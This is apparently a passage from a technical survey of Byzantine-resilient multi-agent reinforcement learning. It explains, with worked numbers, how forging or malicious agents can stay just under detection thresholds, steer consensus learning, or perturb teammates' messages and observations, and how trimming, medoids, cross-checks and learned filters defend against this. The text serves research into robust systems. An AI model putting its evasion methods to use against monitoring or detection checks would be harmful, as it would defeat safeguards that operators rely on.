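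The drone's reputation score for each neighbour records only whether messages passed. It leaves out the direction of the difference, which would expose this forger. Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send a running average of its own updates, so that random errors largely cancel and a constant push in one direction stands out. The drone could similarly average each neighbour's differences over time. The forger's average would stay at (−4, +4), while the average for a nearby honest neighbour with random errors would shrink.

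This memory needs stable identities. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that attackers who stay within the thresholds of one history-based check have negligible influence on learning, provided they cannot change identities during training.

A simpler memory is a running sum. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared tests that judge each sensor reading separately with tests that accumulate deviations. One accumulating test adds each new deviation to a sum, subtracts a fixed allowance, never lets the sum fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. Suppose the drone uses an allowance of 2 and a limit of 2, and keeps the threshold of 4. A nearby honest neighbour scoring 1.5 keeps its sum at zero. The forger's first lie can still score 4, which takes the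 sum to the limit. Every later lie can score at most 2, so the forger can push only half as hard from the second message on.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold would catch more small lies, but it would also reject more honest neighbours, because their reports can differ from the drone's own estimates. Suppose an honest neighbour flies where the jammer disturbs channel 1 and truthfully reports (3, 9). The score is (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, and the drone rejects the message. The rejection does no harm at the drone's present position, since merging would have given (6.75, 6), which is slightly further from the truth overall than its own (8, 5). But after five such reports the neighbour's reputation is 0.164, the same as the crude forger's, and the drone will rarely choose this neighbour even when the drone flies into the same area and needs this information. Research on federated learning,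 in which many devices train a shared model on their own data, has produced theory on honest participants that differ.

The table applies several thresholds to the same messages. Its last column gives the fewest lies a forger needs to flip the drone's choice, assuming that each lie stays within the threshold, the drone uses a channel once after each lie, and the learning rate is 0.5. The forger does best by putting the whole of each lie on channel 2, which the drone isn't using and so never corrects.

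| Threshold | Honest, nearby (score 1.5) | Honest, elsewhere (score 4.5) | Crude forgery (score 11.5) | Lies needed to flip the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rejected | rejected | rejected | 10 |
| 2 | accepted | rejected | rejected | 5 |
| 4 | accepted | rejected | rejected | 3 |
| 5 | accepted | accepted | rejected | 2 |
| 7 | accepted | accepted | rejected | 1 |
| 12 | accepted | accepted | accepted | 1 |

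A threshold of 2 looks best here, but only because the example has one nearby honest neighbour with small errors. If that neighbour's reports were sometimes off by 3, the drone would reject those. At a threshold of 1, the drone accepts none of the three messages, so it learns almost alone, and a patient forger can still win with ten false reports. Trying channel 2 occasionally would help at every threshold, because each trial moves an inflated estimate halfway back to 6.

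The last column depends on the threshold multiplied by the learning factor ω. A message that passes the check can change the drone's two estimates by at most this product on average, which is 0.25 × 4 = 1 here. The check limits the harm each message can do, but not the number of messages. Halving ω would halve the harm from every lie, but also what the drone gains from an honest neighbour.

The same product appears in a proof by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. In their method, BALANCE, each participant accepts a neighbour's model only if its distance from the participant's own model is below a threshold, then gives the average of the accepted models a fixed weight. They prove that when the error being minimised has a single lowest point, learning under attack approaches that point as fast as it would without an attack, but stops short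 of it. One part of the remaining error is proportional to the threshold multiplied by the weight on the neighbours' models. The proof assumes that all participants draw their data from the same source, though the experiments drop this assumption.

BALANCE also tightens its threshold during training, because honest models should grow more alike. With the default settings, the threshold falls from 30% of the length of the participant's own model, treated as a vector, to about 11%. The drone's pair (8, 5) has a length of 9.4, so its threshold would start at 2.8 and end at 1.0. The nearby neighbour's message is a distance of 2.1 away, so it would pass at first, but at the end only if the two sets of estimates had moved closer together. A jammer that changes channel late in training would break the assumption that honest models grow more alike.

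The rules so far reject a message that differs too much from the drone's own parameters, but the drone could trim it instead. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) describes this approach, called clipping, in which a receiver moves any distant set of parameters to the edge of a ball around its own. If the drone shrank the differences in the forged (0, 20) until they scored 4, the merge would give about (7.3, 6.3). The drone would stay on channel 1, but a second such message could change its choice. Clipping leaves the honest neighbour elsewhere some influence, but it also gives some to the crudest forgery, which a plain check would have rejected.

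Urbina and colleagues measured the trade-off on a room-sized water treatment plant. They assumed an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays just below it. Such an attacker is never detected, so instead of counting detected attacks they compared the damage an undetected attacker could do with the average time between false alarms. In one test the attacker falsified the reading of a tank's water level to make the tank overflow. Judging each reading separately prevented the overflow only at very small thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The running sum prevented it at a setting that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes. These numbers come from one plant and its sensors, so they don't carry over to drones, but the same method would work for a swarm. It would compare the drop in video quality that an undetected forger can cause with the number of honest messages the swarm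 throws away.

Shrestha and Joshi measured both kinds of error in simulated federated learning. Fifty participants trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and a fifth of them deliberately used wrong labels. When participants' data differed moderately, the screening rule accepted 90.3% of honest updates and 4.2% of malicious ones. When the data differed greatly and the thresholds stayed the same, it accepted 76.9% and 11.5%, so both errors grew. Moving the threshold would have reduced one error and increased the other, but they did not test other values. Their attackers also followed a fixed rule and did not try to stay within the thresholds.

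In the harder of these two settings, weighting updates by trust without rejecting any gave a final accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 95.3% with screening, even though it let in every malicious update. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often attackers send. *PHY-Layer Spoofing Detection With Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2016) treats this as a game in which a receiver chooses the threshold of its test for spoofed radio signals and the spoofers choose how often to attack. If the drone chose its threshold this way, it would tighten the check when forgeries were common and loosen it when they were rare. The forger could respond by staying quiet until the check was loose.

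## Networks that average their learning parameters

A drone in the Xiamen scheme can reject every message and still learn its task, because its own rewards show which channels work. Learning alone does not work when a team wants to maximise the average of its members' rewards but each member sees only its own, because each agent would learn only what is good for itself. Sending every reward to everyone may take too much communication, or the members may want to keep their rewards private. In decentralised actor-critic learning, neighbours instead average their learning parameters, with no central server.

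Each agent trains two models. The actor is its policy. The critic estimates the value V(s) of a situation s, which is the total future reward to expect from there. At each step the agent does four things:

1. It acts, sees the next situation s′ and its own reward r, and computes the error δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s), much as in Q-learning.
2. It changes the critic's weights a little in the direction that reduces this error.
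3. It changes the actor so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.
4. It sends the critic's new weights to its neighbours, receives theirs, and replaces its own with a weighted average of them all.

The agents usually also share and average a third model, which estimates the team's average reward. Each agent's actor learns from this estimate instead of the agent's private reward.

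Suppose two agents always get rewards of 4 and 10 and look only one step ahead. Without averaging, their critics would settle at 4 and 10. If the agents average their critics' parameters after every step, both critics settle at 7, the team's average reward.

The same example shows why these agents are hard to protect. The agent that gets 4 cannot use its own experience to check a neighbour's 10. Honest agents' parameters differ because their rewards differ, so the drone scheme's content check would reject the information the agent needs.

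### One member that never gives way

Averaging brings agents to a shared value because every agent moves towards the others. An agent that keeps sending the same value and never moves will pull the rest towards it. Let x be a learner's value for one weight and m the false value that it receives each round. With learning factor ω, the weighted average given earlier becomes

x ← (1 − ω) · x + ω · m

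Subtracting m from both sides shows that the distance between x and m is multiplied by 1 − ω each round. With ω = 0.25, the distance after ten rounds is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of its initial value, however large the lie was.

The learner's own experience moves x back towards the true value. Suppose that before each merge the learner moves x a fraction α of the way there. Then x settles between the true value and the false one, and the true value's share is α(1 − ω) / (α(1 − ω) + ω). With ω = 0.25, this share is 23% for α = 0.1 and 3% for α = 0.01. Proofs that actor-critic learning converges need the learning rate α to fall towards zero so that random errors cancel, but the averaging weights do not fall with it. In the long run, x therefore converges to the false value.

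An attacker can also influence agents that it never contacts. Suppose agent A averages its own value with those of the attacker and agent B, while B averages only with A. Both start at 0, and the attacker sends 100 every round. After ten rounds, A is at 87 and B is at 81.

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that one malicious agent can make the whole team pursue its goal in the full learning algorithm. The malicious agent is a genuine member of the network. It trains its critic properly on its own reward and sends the same weights to all its neighbours, but skips the averaging step. The other agents' critics and reward estimates then converge, with probability one, to the values that fit the malicious agent's reward alone, and their actors learn from these estimates. The malicious agent can also choose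 the team's goal by inventing its own rewards.

The proof covers one malicious agent, a network that is connected on average, and linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the situation. The simulation used neural networks instead. Five agents moved on a 6 × 6 grid, each with its own target cell. An agent lost a point for every cell between itself and its target, and another for every collision. Every agent heard from all the others and weighted all five sets of parameters equally. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five reached their targets. When one agent was malicious, only that agent reached its target. Apart from collisions, the malicious agent's reward depended only on its own position, so the critic it imposed gave the other four almost no reason to go to their own targets.

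In this attack, the malicious agent sends the weights that any selfish learner would arrive at, so a neighbour that looked at a single message would see nothing odd.

### Replacing the average

The simplest defence is to replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. Suppose a learner has to combine 7, 8, 9, 11 and 100, and the 100 is false. The four honest values average 8.75, but the mean of all five is 27. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The median is the middle value. The medoid is the received value with the smallest total distance to the others. Here it is 9, with a total of 2 + 1 + 2 + 91 = 96, against 97 for 8, 98 for 11, 100 for 7 and 365 for 100.

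The soft medoid is a weighted average of all the values. Each value's weight is proportional to exp(−D/T), where D is its total distance to the others. The temperature T sets how sharply the weights fall as D increases. The result approaches the medoid as T nears zero and the plain mean as T becomes very large.

| Rule | False value is 100 | False value is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.0 | 9.4 |
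| Trimmed mean | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Median | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Medoid | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Soft medoid, T = 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Soft medoid, T = 10 | 8.8 | 9.3 |

All the alternatives to the mean remove most of the harm from the crude lie of 100, but none returns exactly 8.75. The trimmed mean has the same error whether the attacker sends 12 or 100, so the attacker gains nothing by exaggerating. For the soft medoid at T = 10, the subtle lie of 12 does more harm than the crude one.

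The median and the medoid are the same for single numbers but can differ for whole sets of weights. Agents usually take the median of each weight separately, which can produce a set unlike any that was sent. For example, the median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), which isn't a mixture of the three. The medoid is always one of the sets that the neighbours sent, and the soft medoid is a mixture of those sets.

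### An attack designed for the rule

In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues (2022) built attacks that exploit the rule agents use to merge parameters. The attacker trains a copy of the learner to produce a set of harmful weights. It then intercepts the parameters one agent sends to another and replaces them, so that each merge moves the receiver a step towards the harmful weights.

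If the network averages its parameters, the attacker can calculate the false value from the result it wants. To make the mean of five values equal 12 when the other four are 7, 8, 9 and 11, it sends 5 · 12 − 35 = 25. If the network takes the median, the false value must itself be the middle one, here between 8 and 9. The attacker can still choose a value for each weight separately, but from a much narrower range. Both attacks assume the attacker knows the network's structure, the merging rule and everything the other neighbours send, so they test the defences under harsh conditions.

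Each agent in this study learns the same task in its own copy of the environment, so no agent's actions affect another's. Like the drones, the agents could learn alone, and they share parameters only to learn better. Eight agents learned two simulated control tasks, making a two-legged robot run and balancing a pole. The soft medoid gave the highest average reward without an attack. It also did best on the running task under both attacks, while the plain medoid lost performance. The attack on averaging did more harm than the attack on the median, as expected from the arithmetic. Bhowmick and colleagues note that they designed no attack for the medoid or the soft medoid, so an attacker who knew that the agents used them might do more harm.

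The main guarantee for both medoid rules is a breakdown point of about half, meaning that about half the values must be false before they can push the result arbitrarily far. In a neighbourhood of five, counting the learner itself, two false values cannot push the result to infinity, but three can. This guarantees only that the result stays finite, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that it stays good. The guarantee also depends on having enough neighbours, and in the simulated network four of the eight agents had only one. With two values, each is equally far from the other, so the medoid is a tie and the soft medoid is the plain average, which left those four agents with no protection from a lying neighbour.

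Bhowmick and colleagues also proved that learning with either rule converges for linear models when there is no attacker. Their theorem that merging never increases the group's total error does not hold in general, because a rule that follows the majority helps only when the majority is closer to the truth. Suppose the correct value is 0, and in a fully connected group of five, two agents hold 0 and three hold 1. The medoid is 1, so all five adopt it, and the total error rises from 3 to 5. The proof bounds the error by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of merging weights, which is not a valid bound for matrices of this kind.

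### How many neighbours may lie

In teams with private rewards, the usual defence is trimming, in which each agent drops the H largest and H smallest values it receives. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the group that published the attack, gives two conditions for trimming to work. No honest agent may have more than H Byzantine neighbours, and the network must be (2H + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Without this, two groups could each trim away the other's values as extremes and never agree. With one Byzantine agent per neighbourhood, the network must be 3-robust, which rules out sparse networks such as a ring.

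Trimming each weight separately leaves the attacker a range of acceptable values for every weight. Figura and colleagues point out that an attacker can inflate selected weights within these ranges, and the small errors can add up to a large error in the critic's output. In their method, the receiver instead uses each neighbour's whole set of weights to calculate one number, an estimate of the error that the neighbour found in the current situation, and trims these numbers. A Byzantine agent can therefore influence only one number per step, however many weights it sends. The team's policy then converges near a local optimum, provided that the Byzantine agents' behaviour eventually settles down.

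Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* that no method can guarantee more than an approximate answer when some agents are Byzantine. A small example illustrates their argument. Five agents, each connected to all the others, always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At most one is Byzantine, and the honest agents want to learn the average reward of the honest ones. If agent 1 is Byzantine, the right answer is 3.5. If agent 5 is Byzantine, it is 2.5. If the Byzantine agent follows the rules perfectly in both cases, agents 2, 3 and 4 receive the same messages, so they must reach the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case. Neither a better filter nor a reputation score can help, because the messages are identical in every round.

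Hairi and colleagues then set a weaker goal, a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards that gives weight to as many of those agents as possible. Suppose five agents have rewards of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5. If agent 5 is the liar, the average must lie between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is the liar, it must lie between 2 and 5. Agents 2, 3 and 4 can't tell which is the case, so their answer must be 2, which gives agent 1's reward no weight even when agent 1 is honest. In general, with up to f Byzantine agents, no method can guarantee that fewer than f honest agents get zero weight. In a team of ten with two liars, a method can therefore guarantee weight to at most six of the eight honest agents.

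Their algorithm uses a trimmed mean and needs at least 3f + 1 agents. They prove that the honest agents come to agree, but only for a critic with a single weight, and the value they agree on may keep drifting. Their experiment went beyond the proof by using 40 weights per critic. Ten agents, two of them malicious, learned to judge a fixed random policy in a task where agents must cover a set of landmarks. Because the policy was fixed, the experiment tests only the critic's half of the learning. Trimming did best overall under three kinds of attack. Even under an attack aimed at trimming, its errors were close to those of plain averaging with no attacker.

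The same tests show that agreement between agents is poor evidence that their values are accurate. Krum, a rule that picks the one received set of parameters closest to a group of the others, kept the agents in close agreement under all three attacks, but on values with large errors. An agent that judged its neighbours by whether they agreed with one another would not have detected the problem.

### Exact learning when only the links lie

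The impossibility result depends on uncertainty about which agents' rewards should count. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid it by assuming that every agent is honest and that the attacker can only alter or block messages on up to F links in each round. Every agent's rewards then count, so the correct answer is well defined.

Trimming would still miss that answer, because it makes the exchange one-sided. Suppose A drops B's value as an extreme, but B keeps A's. Only B then moves towards the other's value, so A's rewards influence the final result more than B's do.

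Lee and Panagou's agents cross-check the values they receive to keep the exchange even. Each agent sends its Q-value to its neighbours, then passes on the values it receives from them. An agent therefore gets several copies of the same value by different routes, and it accepts the value only if at least 3F + 1 copies match. If one link is attacked per round (F = 1), the attacker can falsify at most three of the copies that reach any one agent. In the first round it can send a false value to the agents at both ends of the link, who then pass it on, and in the second it can alter one more copy. Four matching copies must therefore include a genuine one. If the network has enough overlapping routes, the agents learn the exact optimal values with probability one. In simulation, the method found the optimum, while earlier methods failed under the same attack.

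This method requires more communication. An agent with ten neighbours sends ten numbers in the first round and up to a hundred in the second. The network must also be dense, since two agents can exchange values only if enough routes connect them. Checking that a network has enough routes is quick, whereas checking that a large network is robust enough for trimming can be impractical.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), by the same two researchers, extends the method to actor-critic learning. The proof again gives exact convergence, for linear models and for networks whose links change over time. They also tested the method with nonlinear models on a robot formation task. The agents in this version relay whole sets of weights, so the extra traffic is far heavier than for single Q-values.

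The method does not protect against a Byzantine agent that sends the same false value to everyone, because every relay delivers that value and it passes the cross-check. Against attacks on links, digital signatures could provide some of the same protection with much less traffic, though they could not replace a blocked message.

### Learning whom to heed

None of the rules so far keeps a record of each neighbour's past behaviour. Even if the learner has trimmed a neighbour's parameters a thousand times, it treats that neighbour like any other in the next round. Every majority rule also fails once dishonest neighbours outnumber honest ones. A learner that keeps a record can in principle ignore any number of dishonest neighbours.

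Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, had agents learn this kind of trust. Their task is simpler than training a critic, but false values spread in much the same way. Agents on a square grid each hold a 0 or a 1, and 1 is correct. In every round, an agent sends its value to its neighbours, then adopts one at random from its own value and those it received. Unreliable agents always send 0. Each reliable agent keeps a trust mark of 1 or 0 for every neighbour and ignores those marked 0. It uses Q-learning to learn when to change a mark. The state is its current set of marks, the action is to flip one mark or none, and the reward is +1 if the agent and all its neighbours hold 1, and −1 otherwise.

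Fung and colleagues ran 30 repetitions on grids of 9 and 16 agents, with up to three quarters of the agents unreliable. Each repetition had 20,000 training episodes of 30 rounds. The number of reliable agents that ended with the correct value was higher than when all agents trusted each other. This was also true when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random, and performance stayed similar on grids of up to 100 agents.

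However, the agents did not learn to identify unreliable neighbours well. They trusted few neighbours of either kind and often preferred their own value, and two agents rarely trusted each other. This may be partly because of the reward. An agent next to a neighbour that always holds 0 can never earn +1, however it marks its neighbours, so the agents that most need to learn whom to distrust get no useful signal. Some of the improvement may come from agents listening to their neighbours less, because an agent that ignores everybody is always right when every reliable agent starts with the correct value. Fung and colleagues compared their method with trusting everyone and with perfect knowledge of who is reliable, but not with trusting no one.

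The training reward also depends on the correct answer, which has to come from outside the network. A team with private rewards has no such source. The marks are also tied to particular neighbours, so if a reliable neighbour became unreliable after training, the agent's learned behaviour would be out of date.

Advice is easier for a learner to judge, because the learner can act on it and see what reward follows. *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that ask one another for advice while some advisers lie. The learner adds random noise to the advisers' rewards, then uses the noisy rewards to choose its advisers. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can change the probability of an outcome. Ye and colleagues report that the technique reduces the influence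 of malicious agents without the learner having to identify them.

The survey *More Than Privacy* (2020) describes choosing an adviser with the exponential mechanism, which picks each adviser with probability proportional to exp(k · score), where k is smaller when privacy is stronger. If an honest adviser has a score of 8 and a malicious one has a score of 2, the learner picks the malicious adviser 5% of the time at k = 0.5 and 35% of the time at k = 0.1. Stronger privacy therefore makes the learner worse at avoiding liars it already has evidence against, but it also limits what an adviser can gain by building up a good record before it starts to lie.

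Differential privacy also has a fixed budget, and each noisy choice uses some of it. The learner therefore has to ration its requests for advice, which limits both the traffic and the number of chances a lying agent has to mislead it.

Reputation scores take almost no storage, but they take time to build and are unreliable early on. Honest agents' parameters differ most at the start of training, when a learner has the least experience to judge them by. *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021) reports that a system with a central server marked an honest agent as a probable adversary early in training and cleared it later. The system could clear the agent because it kept receiving evidence about it, whereas a drone in the Xiamen scheme gets no more evidence from a neighbour it has stopped choosing.

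## Trained teams that filter false messages at run time

Checks on shared parameters no longer help once training ends, but false observations can still mislead the agents. A trained policy takes its teammates' messages as input at every step and relies on them because the messages it received in training were usually true. It has also stopped learning, so unlike the drones in the Xiamen scheme, it cannot correct itself and repeats its mistake whenever it receives the same false report.

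### What one lying teammate can do

In many trained teams, each message is a short list of numbers, not a readable fact such as a position. The agents learn during training what to put in the list and how to use it. A receiver cannot check such a list the way a hunter can check a report of prey in a cell it can see.

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, measured how much false messages harm teams of this kind. They trained teams with three established communication methods, then made one randomly chosen agent Byzantine. The agent kept choosing its actions as before, but a second neural network altered its messages. That network learned by trial and error, with a reward whenever the team lost one and a penalty for moving far from the original message. The attacker did not need its teammates' weights, but it needed a long period of practice against the team.

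In one task, three predators hunted six prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Each predator saw only the cells around it, and catching a prey took at least two predators at once. At the start of the attacker's training, its false messages were little more than random noise, and the team's total reward barely changed. After training, the attacker cut that reward by 40%, and by 33% in a version that punished failed catches. Tests with random noise can therefore greatly underestimate the harm a trained attacker could do.

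In another task, cars crossed road junctions while seeing only the cells next to them. On a small map with up to five cars, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%. On a larger map with up to twenty cars, the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, but the 88.75% figure has a margin of about 7 points either way, so the drop may be due to chance. The attack also sharply reduced the win rate of teams playing StarCraft II, a combat video game.

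Xue and colleagues then trained a filter made of two networks, one that estimated the probability that each message was false and one that rebuilt the suspicious messages. They trained it with labels that marked which messages the attacker had altered. The filter raised the success rate on the small traffic map to 96.4% and restored most of the lost reward in the hunting task. When they froze the filter and let the attacker resume learning in the hunting task, the team's reward fell again, by about 30% in the easier version and 20% in the harder one.

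To fix this, they kept a growing collection of attackers and filters. In each round, a new attacker learned to beat the current mixture of filters, and a new filter learned to beat the current mixture of attackers. In the hunting and StarCraft tasks, the resulting filters earned 2% to 11% more expected reward than a filter trained against a single attacker. The gain is modest, and the method needs a simulator in which both sides can play many thousands of games.

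### Attackers with less access or better aim

The attacker in these tests learned from the team's reward, which an outsider would rarely see. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies how much harm an attacker can do without seeing rewards, actions or policies. This attacker can only read the observations of deployed agents and add small errors to them.

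The attack exploits the fact that teammates looking at the same surroundings have related observations. It has three steps:

1. The attacker records the agents' observations for a while.
2. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates.
3. At every later step, it changes all the observations slightly, in the direction that makes this network's predictions worst. No single number may change by more than a fixed limit.

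The agents then disagree about where things are. For example, two hunters that need to trap the same prey head for different cells. According to the abstract, 1,000 recorded samples are enough for the attack, but the main experiments used 5,000. Earlier attacks needed millions of samples.

A simpler version of the attack needs no recordings. It pushes the agents' observations in perpendicular directions. Suppose two hunters each receive the prey's position as a pair of coordinates, and the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.1. The attacker adds (0.1, 0.1) to one pair and (0.1, −0.1) to the other, so one hunter sees the prey too far to the upper right and the other too far to the lower right. These errors are perpendicular because their dot product, 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1, is 0. For longer observations, the attacker gets perpendicular errors from a Hadamard matrix, a table of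 +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 simulated tasks in foraging, warehouse work and StarCraft. The agents' performance fell fastest in foraging tasks that required all of them to act together. The simpler attack matched or beat the trained one in several tasks where agents saw little of their surroundings, but in three of the six StarCraft tasks it did little better than random noise. The trained attack generally needed to reach at least half the agents, which is a lot of access for an outsider to gain.

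This attack also undermines content authentication, the usual basis for a defence, by altering the local experience that each message is compared with. The filters described below assume that each agent's own sensors are sound.

*Finding the Weakest Link* gives the attacker much more knowledge, including the victim's network weights, which the attacker needs to compute the gradients that locate weak points. For each message, the attacker adds up the sizes of the gradients. It picks the agent with the largest totals as its victim, alters the messages with the highest totals, and acts only when the totals exceed a threshold.

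It also changes what the attack aims for. Suppose a victim values three actions at 10, 9.9 and 2. Earlier attacks were designed only to stop the victim from taking the best action, so the victim might take the one worth 9.9 and lose almost nothing. One new version pushes the victim toward the worst action, which does the most harm but is harder to achieve. Another weights each action by its gap from the best, here 0.1 and 8, to balance the harm against the chance of success.

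The method had the greatest impact in half of the thirty scenarios, where it beat other attacks by 42% on average. Choosing messages this way did at least as well as choosing them at random in almost every scenario. Some teams scored higher under attack than without it, which means they were poorly trained. An attack can push such a team out of a bad habit, so these results may misstate the harm to a well-trained team.

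### A filter that leaves the policy alone

Retraining a policy to withstand false messages takes a lot of resources, and an operator who bought a finished policy may be unable to do it. *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) instead proposes a filter between a drone's radio and its policy. The policy does not change, and the filter learns only from normal flights, so it needs no examples of attacks.

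The test swarm has three simulated drones that fly in a V formation in two dimensions. Each drone knows its own position and velocity, where its place in the formation is, and where the mission ends. It gets the other two drones' positions from their broadcasts. Rudzītis and Chiumento trained the policy for 2 million steps with perfect communication and recorded 100 normal flights of up to 200 steps. With three drones, that gives about 60,000 examples of normal behaviour.

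The filter measures how well each report fits the drone's previous report and the reports of the other drones. It also compares the drone's reported movement with its reported speed. For example, a neighbour that was at (10, 4) and moving 2 metres east per step should now be at about (12, 4). A report of (12.1, 4) is off by 0.1 metres, and a report of (15, 4) is off by 3 metres.

The filter applies the Local Outlier Factor to this error. This method compares how densely the recorded examples lie around a new point with how densely they lie around that point's 20 nearest neighbours. If the neighbours are typically 0.1 apart and the new point is 0.5 from them, the point lies in a much emptier region and counts as an outlier. The filter gives a yes or no for each message. Despite the system's name, it keeps no trust score that rises and falls with a neighbouring agent's behaviour.

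A message that passes goes to the policy unaltered. If it fails, the drone replaces it with an estimate, because the policy expects a complete input. The estimate can be the average of recent reports, or a straight line through the last two trusted reports, extended by one step. The average cut the formation error by 13% more than the extended line did. The policy uses relative positions, which hardly change while the formation holds, so averaging past reports adds little lag. Extending a line also magnifies errors. If each report has an independent error of typical size 1, an average of three reports has an error of about 0.6, and the extended line has one of about 2.2.

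Rudzītis and Chiumento tested three faults:

- Frozen messages repeat the last known value, as in a replay attack or a lost connection.
- Offset messages add a constant error, as a faulty sensor or a compromised drone might.
- Noisy messages add random errors.

The filter detected altered messages with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1. This score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of false messages flagged. Comparing each report with the previous one scored 0.997 on its own, while comparing reports from different drones scored only 0.623. In a swarm of three, a drone that receives two conflicting reports has no third neighbour to help it tell which is false.

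The filter had a much smaller effect on flight, reducing the formation error by 6.8% on average. The error fell by 9.5% for noisy messages, 6.8% for offsets and 3.8% for frozen messages. The reduction was 8.3% when a tenth of the messages were faulty and about 6% when two or three tenths were. Rudzītis and Chiumento suggest that frozen messages are hard to notice because the swarm often changes slowly, so an old position still looks plausible.

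The filter detects false reports almost perfectly but brings only a small benefit, which suggests that the weak point is the values it substitutes for them. Detecting a false report doesn't reveal the true value. It is also unclear how much of the damage the filter repairs, because the figures compare filtered and unfiltered swarms under faults and give no error for fault-free flight. If that error were 1 metre, a 6.8% cut would remove about three quarters of the damage when faults raise the error to 1.1 metres, but only about a seventh when they raise it to 2 metres.

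The harm from false alarms is also unclear. Rudzītis and Chiumento set the filter to treat the most unusual 5% of the normal recordings as outliers. If new flights resembled the recordings, the filter would replace good data in about ten of every 200 steps. Yet the reported accuracy, also 0.999, allows only one error in a thousand, so the filter must have flagged far fewer than 5% of honest messages, or the test must have contained few of them. A strict setting loses honest information here, as it did for the drone choosing a channel.

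Offsets may have been easy to detect because the tests altered some messages in a stream and not others, so each false position jumped away from the one before. A constant offset that never stops produces only one jump, and an attacker that shifts the position gradually, like the forger in the channel example, produces none. At a centimetre per step, the reported position is 2 metres off after 200 steps. Rudzītis and Chiumento propose testing attackers that imitate normal behaviour next.

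They also note that the filter's model of normal flight never changes. A swarm that meets strong wind or adopts a new formation would send honest reports unlike any in the recordings.

### Giving doubtful messages less weight

Accepting or rejecting each message outright wastes evidence when a message is only somewhat suspicious. An earlier method by Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave less weight to messages that didn't fit what nearby robots should be reporting, but Xue and colleagues observed that it works only with policies that use attention. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADMAC, a policy designed around the same idea.

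ADMAC keeps each message's influence on an agent's decision separate. In most trained policies, a neural network mixes all the messages together, which makes their individual influences hard to tell apart. An ADMAC agent first gives each possible action a preference based on its own observations. Each message then raises or lowers these preferences by an amount multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The agent converts the resulting preferences into a probability for each action.

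Suppose an agent's own observations give a preference of 1 for left and 0 for right, and a forged message adds 4 to right. At full weight, the totals are 1 and 4, and the agent goes right 95% of the time. If the reliability weight is 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.4, and it goes right 35% of the time, compared with 27% without the message. Yu and colleagues prove that the action a message favours most always becomes more likely as the message's weight rises.

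A second network sets the weight from the message, the agent's current observation and its memory of earlier observations. For example, the weight should be low if a message places a target where the agent has already searched and found nothing. To train this network, Yu and colleagues let a trained team play, replaced some messages with random or deliberately harmful ones, and labelled about 300,000 examples. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would have chosen without interference. The label therefore measures whether a message is useful, not whether it is true, so a false message can count as reliable and a true but misleading one as unreliable.

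The experiments tested teams of five on three tasks: collecting food, finding prey on a grid and hunting treasure. The attackers used four methods that the network had not trained on, although three had the same goal as an attack it had trained on. Teams using ADMAC finished tasks in the fewest steps overall. Training a policy under attack, the standard alternative, also helped against strong attacks, but made the team slightly slower when nobody attacked.

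Yu and colleagues also tested a perfect judge of reliability, which is possible only in a simulation. It did better than the trained judge, so the weakness lies in judging messages, not in weighting them. As with any content check, judging is hardest when a message carries information that only its sender has. In the treasure task, for example, an agent cannot collect its own treasure and has to find its teammates' treasures, but only the teammates know where those are.

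ADMAC cannot protect an already trained policy, because the policy must have this separable form from the start. ADMAC also needs examples of attacks for training.

### Watching what teammates do

Agents can often see a teammate's actions even when they cannot check its messages. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) uses this to detect a teammate that an attacker has taken over. Each agent has a neural network for every teammate, trained on normal games, that predicts the probabilities of the teammate's possible next actions from the agent's own observations.

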